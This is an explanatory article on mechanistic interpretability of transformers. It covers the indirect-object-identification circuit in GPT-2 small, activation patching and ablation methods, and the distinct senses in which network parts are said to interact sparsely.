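# Sparse-interaction assumptions in mechanistic interpretability

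## How is a transformer divided into parts, and how is a circuit found?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training automatically sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, but nobody records what any of them is for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) breaks the work into three steps: divide the network into parts, propose a function for each part, and test the proposal.

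An explanation built this way is useful only if it is much smaller than the network. Most methods in the field therefore assume some kind of sparse interaction. They assume that only a few parts matter for a given behaviour, that each of these depends on few others, and that effects measured one part at a time roughly add up. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how one divides the network into parts and how one measures their effects. In most current language models, the network is a transformer.

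### The residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Inside a transformer, each position in the text has its own vector (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the main example below). This vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each layer then reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

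Two kinds of component write to the stream: attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The comparison yields a set of weights, called the attention pattern. The head uses these weights to sum a third set of vectors, the values, from the same positions, then applies a linear map and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP block works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to the result.

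Textbooks usually describe the heads of a layer as a single operation that joins their results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is mathematically the same as letting each head add its own vector. The final state of the stream at a position is then a plain sum:

r = e + Σ h + Σ m

Here e is the embedding, the h terms are the outputs of all attention heads, and the m terms are the outputs of all MLP blocks. To get the logits, the model rescales r (a step called layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. If the rescaling factor is held constant, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component.

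This sum is exact, but it describes only the last step of the computation. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream that already contains everything the earlier layers added, so changing a head in layer 3 can also change the layer 9 head's term in the sum. The causal effects of components therefore don't necessarily add, even though their outputs do.

### From a sum to a graph

Whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. Elhage and colleagues calculate the strength of this direct link from the weights alone, by multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one. They call the product a virtual weight.

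One can therefore draw a transformer as a computation graph, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this graph "factorized" when every node has an edge from every earlier node. The factorized graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. With the embedding and the output, that makes 158 nodes and 11,611 edges, or 32,491 edges if one counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

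A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Miller and colleagues say, more carefully, that the subgraph "is alleged to" implement the behaviour. Their caution is reasonable because anyone can draw a subgraph, and the claim that it implements the behaviour needs to be tested.

### What counts as a part

Nodes can also be larger or smaller than heads and MLP blocks. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026) surveys the options and finds a trade-off between units that are easy to search and units that are easy to understand. Whole layers are few, but all information has to pass through them, so replacing a layer's full output with its output on another text makes the model behave as if it had received that text. Attention heads are also few enough to test one by one, but a single head usually has several unrelated functions.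 Neurons are the smallest units the architecture provides. The MLP blocks of GPT-2 small have almost 37,000 of them, and many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this view, a network represents concepts, or features, as directions in activation space, and it represents more features than the space has dimensions. The directions therefore can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up a bit of the others that overlap with it, which is called interference. Interference does little harm as long as each feature is rarely active.

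The simplest case is two features that share one dimension, one stored as positive values and the other as negative values. They partly cancel when both are active, but if that seldom happens, a decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

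*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small artificial networks, but described it as "very unclear" what would generalise to real ones. Sharkey and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or just useful in practice. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because such neurons also appear when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons.

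If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned dictionary. A transcoder has the same design, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block.

The units that both methods learn are called dictionary features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) favors transcoders, arguing that a sparse autoencoder feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes a circuit traced through an MLP block too large to use. The dictionaries are large; for example, each transcoder in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has 163,840 features.

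Dictionary features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but they are approximations that researchers have added to the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature sparse autoencoder made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. It is also uncertain how to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

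### Indirect object identification

Much of what researchers know about circuits comes from one type of sentence and one small model, GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues unfinished sentences about two people. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

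The main measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the average was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this measure because it is unaffected by components that raise both logits equally, for instance because some name should come next. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds one unit to the difference does so whatever the others contribute, which is not true of probabilities.

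The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is still the standard test case, although the model is old and far smaller and weaker than current systems, and the task is narrow. Miller and colleagues called it the most studied circuit in any language model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the task again because the answer is a single token and the results can be compared with earlier findings. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of that paper's prompts right, so the near-perfect score from 2022 should not be taken as a fixed property of the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that the circuit is so well known that GPT-5 can describe its main groups of heads on request, which makes it an awkward test for AI systems meant to discover circuits by themselves.

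### Ablation and activation patching

To find out whether a component matters, one can remove it and see what happens to the output. This is ablation. Since the component's output is a vector, removing it means putting some other vector in its place, and researchers mostly choose between three:

- Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros. Zero has no special meaning inside the network, however, and later components may rely on the usual average output. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
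- Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. This deletes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they have in common.
- Resample ablation inserts the output that the component had on one other prompt.

The choice of reference prompts matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". A mean over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every IOI sentence, and the task depends on that information.

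Activation patching extends the idea of resampling. The researcher takes two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that differs in some key respect, and copies an activation from one run into the other. Mueller and colleagues define the component's indirect effect as the resulting change in the chosen measure. The copying can go in either direction:

- Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the right answer disappears, the clean activation was necessary for it.
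- Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the right answer comes back, the activation was sufficient to restore it.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither of these results implies the other. They also warn that patching only reveals components that process the difference between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt names the Louvre instead, patching finds the components that handle the landmark. If the corrupted prompt is an Italian translation, patching finds the components that handle the language and may entirely miss those that recall facts.

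### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards from the output with a more selective method, path patching. Path patching changes a head's output only in the input to one chosen target, and holds all other heads at their original values. They started with the logits as the target and tested every head. Three heads in the last layers strongly supported the right answer, and two worked against it. The three supporting heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. Given arbitrary names, they ranked the input name among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

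The next target was the queries of these three heads, which led to four more heads. Repeating this step back to the first layer produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
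| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token right after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copied information to detect the repeat by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
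| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, but take over when the name movers are missing |

The purpose of the negative name movers is uncertain, but Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Some groups of heads are also less clearly defined than others. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and the eight backup heads are a mixed collection that Wang and colleagues chose using a cut-off they call arbitrary.

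How sparse this circuit looks depends on what one counts. It includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, but each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes only 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

### One patching experiment, step by step

The job of the S-inhibition heads raises a further question, namely what information they pass on. It could be the repeated name itself, or the place where that name first stood. Wang and colleagues separated the two with a noising experiment:

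1. They took clean prompts in the form of the example, with "Mary and John" in the first clause and "John" in the second. The average logit difference was 3.55.
2. For each they made a second prompt with the first two names swapped: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John" and the answer is still "Mary". Only the place of the first "John" is different.
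3. They ran the model on the swapped prompt and saved the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads.
4. They ran the model on the clean prompt, overwrote the outputs of those four heads with the saved ones, and let the model compute everything after them as usual.
5. They read off the new logit difference and averaged it over the dataset.

The average fell to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John", even though "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts. The patched signal steered the name movers away from the first of the two names, which is "John" in the swapped prompt but "Mary" in the clean one.

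The names also matter, though less than position. When the researchers kept the position and replaced the names with random ones, the logit difference fell only to 2.45. When they reversed both kinds of information, it fell to −3.16. Across the six such combinations they ran, the two effects were close to additive at this one point in the network. The logit difference was approximately 2.31 for position plus 0.99 for the name, with each counted as negative when reversed, and the average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

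### Testing a whole circuit

Experiments on single groups do not establish that the 26 heads are enough. To test that, researchers measure faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean, the logit difference was 87% of the original. This tests whether the heads are sufficient as a group when the MLP blocks are intact. Removing any one MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The published circuit therefore consists of attention heads that rely on intact MLP blocks.

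High faithfulness does not show that a circuit is complete either. A reduced version with only 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues added two criteria. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model after the same heads are removed from both. It is minimal if every head in it makes a difference in at least one such test. All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of barely 1% of the logit difference. The circuit did well on completeness when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for sets that would expose a gap, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's entire logit difference.

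The faithfulness score also depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in whether they replaced nodes or edges, which values they inserted, and at which positions. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices on published circuits, including the IOI circuit, the scores often changed considerably. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the circuit.

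## What does it mean to say that parts interact sparsely?

Researchers who say that the parts of a network interact sparsely can mean at least four different things. They often run these together, so it helps to give each a name:

- Few parts: only a small share of the parts matters for a given behaviour.
- Few connections: each part has strong connections to only a few others.
- Low order: the effect of removing several parts at once is the sum of their single effects, plus a few corrections for small groups.
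- Nearness: each part depends mainly on the parts close to it.

Statisticians who design experiments already separate some of these ideas. The textbook chapter *Guiding Principles in the Search for Interactions* distinguishes effect sparsity (few effects are large) from interaction hierarchy (interactions between few factors are more likely to matter than interactions between many). Nearness comes from a different source, *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which described a system as nearly decomposable when the links between its subsystems are weak but not negligible, and weaker than the links within them.

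None of the four claims implies any of the others. The table describes four imaginary networks with 1,000 parts each, and for any two claims, some network in the table satisfies one but not the other.

| Network | Few parts | Few connections | Low order | Nearness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: all parts are in the last layer, and the output adds them up | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chain: each part reads one bit of the input and the result of the part before it, and computes whether the number of 1s so far is odd | No | Yes | No | Yes |
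| Relay: one part in the first layer writes a number that only the output, many layers later, reads | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dense wiring: every part has strong connections to the whole next layer, but only ten parts in one layer vary during the task, and the output is 1 if an odd number of those ten are on | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The chain has a very simple diagram, since each part has only two inputs. But flipping any input bit flips the answer, and whether this raises or lowers the output depends on the other 999 bits, so testing the bits one at a time would explain almost nothing. In the sum, the output depends directly on all 1,000 parts, yet 1,000 single tests describe it completely. A simple circuit diagram is therefore no evidence that effects are additive. This matters because patching components one at a time relies on low-order interactions, while drawing a readable circuit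 relies on few parts and few connections.

In the densely wired network, most of the strong connections carry no signal that varies during the task. We therefore have to specify whether a claim about few connections concerns the weights or how the network uses them on one task.

### Interactions and their order

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) illustrates interactions using words as the parts. A language model trained to judge film reviews gives "Her acting never fails to impress" a score of +0.98. Hiding the word "never" lowers the score to −0.96. Separately, "never" and "fails" each lower the score, but together they raise it strongly, which a single score for each word cannot express.

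For components, the definition starts from ablation. Let d(S) be the drop in the chosen output measure when a researcher ablates the set of parts S. For two parts a and b, the interaction is:

I(a,b) = d(ab) − d(a) − d(b)

If this is zero, the two effects add. If it is positive, removing both parts does more damage than the sum of the single effects, and if it is negative, it does less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), for example, found a positive total in the IOI circuit. Ablating the name movers and their backups together lowered the model's margin for the right name by 1.30, while the eleven single effects sum to 0.67.

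With three parts, one also has to subtract whatever the pairs already explain:

I(a,b,c) = d(abc) − d(ab) − d(ac) − d(bc) + d(a) + d(b) + d(c)

The general rule, known as the Möbius transform, has the same alternating signs:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) d(R), summed over all subsets R of T

Here |T| is the number of parts in T, which is the order of the interaction. The effect of removing nothing, d(∅), is zero, and a first-order term is simply a single effect. Adding the terms back together recovers every joint effect exactly:

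d(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all non-empty subsets T of S

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves this decomposition for activation patching. The decomposition is an identity, so it holds for any network and assumes nothing about sparsity. The low-order claim adds that nearly all terms above the first few orders are close to zero.

A set of n parts has 2ⁿ − 1 terms, one for each non-empty subset. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 325 pairs, 2,600 triples and about 67 million terms in total. A researcher could measure all 10,296 pairs among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ terms. In practice, researchers measure single effects and perhaps a few groups. In a post based mostly on work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions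 is assuming that they are zero.

The low-order claim also combines two assumptions, which Kang and colleagues treat separately. The first is that only a small number K of the terms are non-zero, whatever their order, and the second is that none of these terms involves more than t parts. A network with a single tenth-order interaction satisfies the first, but it satisfies the second only if t is at least 10. A network in which all 10,296 pairs interact slightly satisfies only the second. Kang and colleagues show that even without the second assumption, the number of measurements needed grows with K times n instead of with 2ⁿ, under certain assumptions about where the non-zero terms lie.

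### Sum, AND and OR

The smallest useful examples have two parts, a and b, each either on (1) or off (0). Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Noising switches parts off in the clean run, and denoising switches them on in the corrupted run. The output could be the sum of the two parts, their AND (1 only if both are on) or their OR (1 if at least one is on).

| | Sum | AND | OR |
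|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the clean run | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop from noising a alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop from noising b alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop from noising both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction I(a,b) | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Rise from denoising a alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rise from denoising b alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rise from denoising both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For the sum, both methods give the right answer. For AND, noising finds both parts but counts the same damage twice, because losing either part already brings the output to zero. Denoising one part at a time finds neither. For OR, noising finds neither part, because the other one is still on, while denoising finds both. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND-like structure where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like structure where heads work in parallel, as backup heads do.

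OR also violates effect heredity, a third principle from experimental design, under which an interaction is likely to matter only if some of its members matter on their own. The pair has an interaction of +1 although neither part has an effect alone, so a search that first discards parts with small single effects would never test it. Testing every pair isn't always enough. If three parts feed one OR, removing any one or two of them does nothing, so every single effect and every pair interaction is zero, and only the third-order term is 1.

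To save compute, MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating a whole group at once and comparing the damage with the sum of the single effects. A mismatch proves that something in the group interacts, though not which parts. A match is harder to interpret, because interactions can cancel. For example, suppose the output is (a OR b) + (c AND d) and all four parts are on. Removing all four lowers the output by 2. The single effects are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, so the group looks additive even though a and b have an interaction of +1 and c and d have one of −1.

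The sign of an interaction needs care too, because causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics from which patching borrows its theory, uses the opposite one. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), the mediated interaction is:

(Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀)

The four Y terms are the outputs with both parts on, only one on, and both off. M₁ − M₀ is the change that the cause produces in the mediator, which is 1 in these toy cases. The result is +1 for AND and −1 for OR, the negatives of the values for I(a,b). Both formulas combine the same four outputs, but I(a,b) measures damage to a working model, while the mediated interaction measures how much two parts achieve together beyond what they achieve separately. The mediated interaction also equals the noising effect of one part minus its denoising effect, which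 is 1 − 0 for AND and 0 − 1 for OR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the mediated quantity INT and the ablation quantity xINT. They use both, so a "negative interaction" in their results can mean either kind of gate, depending on the quantity.

### How many terms there are depends on the starting point

I(T) starts from the intact model. One could instead start with every part ablated and measure the effect of restoring parts, as Kang and colleagues do with words. One could also average each effect over all on/off settings of the other parts, which mathematicians call a Fourier transform. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for converting between these versions. The table counts the non-zero terms, excluding the constant, for four functions of ten parts.

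| Function | From the intact model | From everything ablated | Averaged over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AND | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| OR | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Parity (1 if an odd number of parts are on) | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |

Only the sum is equally simple in all three versions. For the other functions, whether there are "few interactions" depends on how they are counted. Geneticists face the same choice when they study how mutations combine. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* compares interactions measured from one reference organism with interactions averaged over all genetic backgrounds, and finds that each version has as many terms as there are measurements and loses no information. The choice therefore affects the length of the description but not its correctness.

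The choice between the ablation and Fourier versions also affects how reliable the estimates are. A tenth-order term in the ablation version adds and subtracts 1,024 measured outputs, so if each has an independent error of the same size, the error of the result is 32 times as large. *SPEX* (2025) uses the Fourier version for this reason, since small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in its terms. The advantage of ablation terms is that each corresponds to an experiment a researcher would actually run.

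### What could "nearby" mean in a transformer?

In many networks, a signal has to pass through every layer in turn, so parts in neighbouring layers are closer together than parts many layers apart. In a transformer, skip connections keep each layer's output in the residual stream, where all later layers can read it. Every earlier component is therefore one edge away in the factorized computation graph. If distance means the number of edges, all earlier components are equally near, and the claim that parts interact mainly with nearby parts doesn't rule any of them out.

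One could count layers instead, and ask whether heads are set up to read mostly from the layers just before their own. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested this using weights alone. For each pair of heads, the coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix through which the earlier head writes, R is one of the matrices through which the later head reads, and the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. C ranges from 0, if the later head ignores everything the earlier one writes, to 1. In GPT-2 small there are 28,512 possible links between heads, counting the query, key and value inputs separately. Richard Wang selected 1,051 of them, or 3.7%, as unusually strong. The median selected link spans five layers, compared with four for all possible links, and the share of pairs with a link roughly doubles with distance.

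How strongly this counts against nearness depends on what "unusually strong" means. The selection compares each pair only with other pairs the same number of layers apart, so it can't show whether distant pairs couple more strongly overall. When the baseline is a random orientation of the two heads, much of the strong coupling is between heads in layers 2 to 6 and heads one to three layers later. The same weights suggest long-range or short-range communication depending on the comparison. The weights also show only which channels exist, and a model may hardly use some of them.

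Under Simon's idea, two parts could also count as near if they belong to the same tightly linked group. The selected links divide the heads into five groups, but each group spans at least eight of the twelve layers. If GPT-2 small is nearly decomposable, its subsystems are therefore not blocks of neighbouring layers.

Distance can also be measured in token positions, since attention heads move information between them. Two components can be in adjacent layers but hundreds of tokens apart, or many layers apart but at nearby tokens.

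### Parts can interact without a direct connection

Even a correct list of strong connections leaves out some of the ways parts affect each other. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Everything in the stream affects the standard deviation, and therefore the scale of what the component reads.

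If part A writes (1, −1, 0, 0) and part B writes (0, 0, 1, −1) to a stream of four numbers, the stream is (1, −1, 1, −1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A later part that reads only the first number after normalization gets 1. If B writes (0, 0, 7, −7) instead, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 5, so the later part gets 0.2. B has changed what the later part receives from A, although B doesn't write to the first number and has no direct connection to A.

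The two parts also interact in the exact sense. Suppose B gives its larger output in the clean run, and ablation sets A to zero and B to its smaller output. Removing A lowers the reading by 0.2. Removing B raises it from 0.2 to 1, which counts as a drop of −0.8. Removing both lowers it by 0.2, so I(A,B) = 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.8.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that layer normalisation's divisor lets each component affect almost every later one. Researchers usually freeze the divisor at its value in the intact run. A logit splits into a sum of one term per component only when the divisor is frozen. This approximation can be poor. For every head in GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues compared it with removing the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the divisor. The average error was 49% of the average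 size of the true effect. The error disappeared when they fine-tuned the model to work without layer normalisation.

Attention produces a similar coupling. A head uses the softmax function to turn its scores for the available tokens into weights. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. Raising one token's weight therefore lowers the others. *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) describes this competition as inherent in softmax.

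Suppose a head chooses between "Mary" and "John". One earlier part raises the score of "Mary" from 0 to 1.1, and another lowers the score of "John" from 2.2 to 0. Since e^1.1 is about 3 and e^2.2 is about 9, the weight on "Mary" is:

- 3/(3+1) = 0.75 with both parts in place
- 1/(1+1) = 0.50 without the part that acts on "Mary"
- 3/(3+9) = 0.25 without the part that acts on "John"
- 1/(1+9) = 0.10 without either

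The single drops are 0.25 and 0.50, which add to 0.75, but the joint drop is 0.65, so the interaction is −0.10. The two parts work at different positions, and neither needs to read anything from the other. Some models replace softmax with a sigmoid function, which computes each weight from its own score alone. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) uses a sigmoid in models of biological cells and describes the weights as decoupled. Using a sigmoid would remove this interaction but not all interactions, because a head still multiplies each weight by a value vector. If one part sets the weight and another sets the value, the product behaves like AND, since it is zero if either is zero.

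All of these interactions come from nonlinear steps. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that if everything after a component is linear, apart from a constant, the mediated interaction between that component and the rest of the stream is zero. If the later computation is smooth but nonlinear, the interaction is at most the size of the change in the component's output, times the size of the change in the rest of the stream, times the greatest curvature of the later computation between the states compared. Halving both changes cuts this limit to a quarter. A network can therefore look almost additive when two very similar prompts are compared, even if the same parts would interact strongly under a bigger change.

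### The same map can be dense or sparse

Sparsity depends on which directions one treats as parts. Take a linear map with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

Each output depends on both inputs, so all four possible connections exist. We can also describe the inputs by their sum and difference, s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂, and do the same for the outputs. Then y₁ + y₂ = 3s and y₁ − y₂ = t. The map is the same, but each new output depends on only one new input, so only two connections remain.

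A change of coordinates can also remove an interaction. The product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction between x₁ and x₂, since neither has any effect when the other is zero. But if s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂, the same product equals s²/4 − t²/4, a function of s plus a function of t, so s and t don't interact. Changing the size of the parts can have the same effect. If two heads joined by an AND are counted as a single part, their interaction is internal to that part and no longer counts as an interaction between parts.

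Finding sparse connections in a single linear map is therefore no discovery, because singular value decomposition always gives input and output directions in which each input affects at most one output. Sparse connections are harder to find in a real network. The network is not linear, so the best directions differ from one input text to the next, and the same directions have to suit both the layer that writes them and the layer that reads them. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) looked for directions that make the interactions between adjacent layers sparse over a whole dataset. They succeeded in a small image classifier, but saw no substantial gain in language models. Their method allowed no more features than dimensions, so this result does not rule out sparse interactions between features in superposition.

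### One circuit per task, and one task per circuit?

Even when all four forms of sparsity hold for some behaviour, a small circuit that researchers find for it may not be the only one. In an OR gate, for example, a alone produces the output, and so does b. If a computation has five steps and either of two parts can perform each step, any choice of one part per step gives a working circuit. There are 2⁵ = 32 such circuits, and none of them contains a part it could do without. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually test only whether a circuit is sufficient, not whether it is the smallest possible. In this example, even proving that a circuit is the smallest possible would not show that it is the only one, because the other 31 are just as small.

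Even if each task has a sparse circuit, the circuits for different tasks may overlap. If each task used 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, at most five tasks could have circuits with no heads in common. Two sets of 26 heads drawn at random would share between four and five heads on average. A few shared heads are therefore weak evidence that two tasks use the same mechanism, especially since one head can have different functions on different texts.

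## How much direct evidence is there that few interactions matter?

Researchers can test whether a few parts or connections of a network are enough for a behaviour by deleting the rest and checking whether the behaviour survives. This test provides little evidence about whether the effects of those parts add. Measuring that requires removing many combinations of parts and comparing the joint effects, which researchers have so far done mostly with words in the prompt and seldom with components of the network. The evidence that a few parts are enough is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that the interactions between them are low-order.

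### A few edges and a few hundred neurons

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) provides an influential early result. It automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each node, ACDC replaces the value of one incoming edge at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt, and measures how much further this moves the model's predictions from the original ones. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

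One test of ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, used the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small prefers two-digit endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges (about 0.2%), and all 68 were in a circuit that other researchers had traced by hand. The manual search also relied on patching, so both could miss the same edges, but the agreement is still impressive for an automatic method.

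The count of 68 edges depends on the threshold and the task, however. The manually identified IOI circuit has 1,041 edges, and ACDC missed its negative name movers unless the threshold was very small. The choice of ablation also made a large difference. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

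*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports sparse circuits made of single neurons. Researchers had generally expected such circuits to be much less sparse, because so many neurons are polysemantic. The paper examines how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Some of the paper's four versions of the task put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

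For each version, they scored the MLP neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then set all other MLP neurons to their average activations and tested the model on 40 new pairs. If m is the average logit difference between the right and the wrong verb form, their measure of faithfulness is:

(m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

Here m(none) is the result with every MLP neuron set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. The reverse test averages only the circuit's neurons and leaves the rest alone, so the same ratio should fall to 0. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, or less than 0.05%, were enough for near-perfect results on both tests.

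Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the MLP block's output vector instead of the neurons themselves. The nonlinear function inside the block acts on each neuron separately, but the individual numbers in the output vector have no special role. Using the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of scoring them closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features. Results were similar for the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. On this task, at least, sparse autoencoder features offered no clear advantage in sparsity over neurons.

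The 200 neurons account for how the MLP blocks handle the difference between singular and plural, not for the model's whole ability to continue a sentence with a verb. Attention heads ran as usual during the test, and the formula subtracts whatever the model can do with all MLP neurons set to their averages, which preserve what the sentences have in common.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges (10% of the candidates, or roughly 100 per neuron) to get above 80% faithfulness. The same behaviour can therefore fit the claim that few parts matter but only weakly support the claim that few connections do.

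A second case study shows how much human selection can go into a readable circuit. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a chat version of the same model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the top five answers, and excluded 12 neurons by hand. They then picked 23 of the remaining 257 neurons that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity changed the top answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

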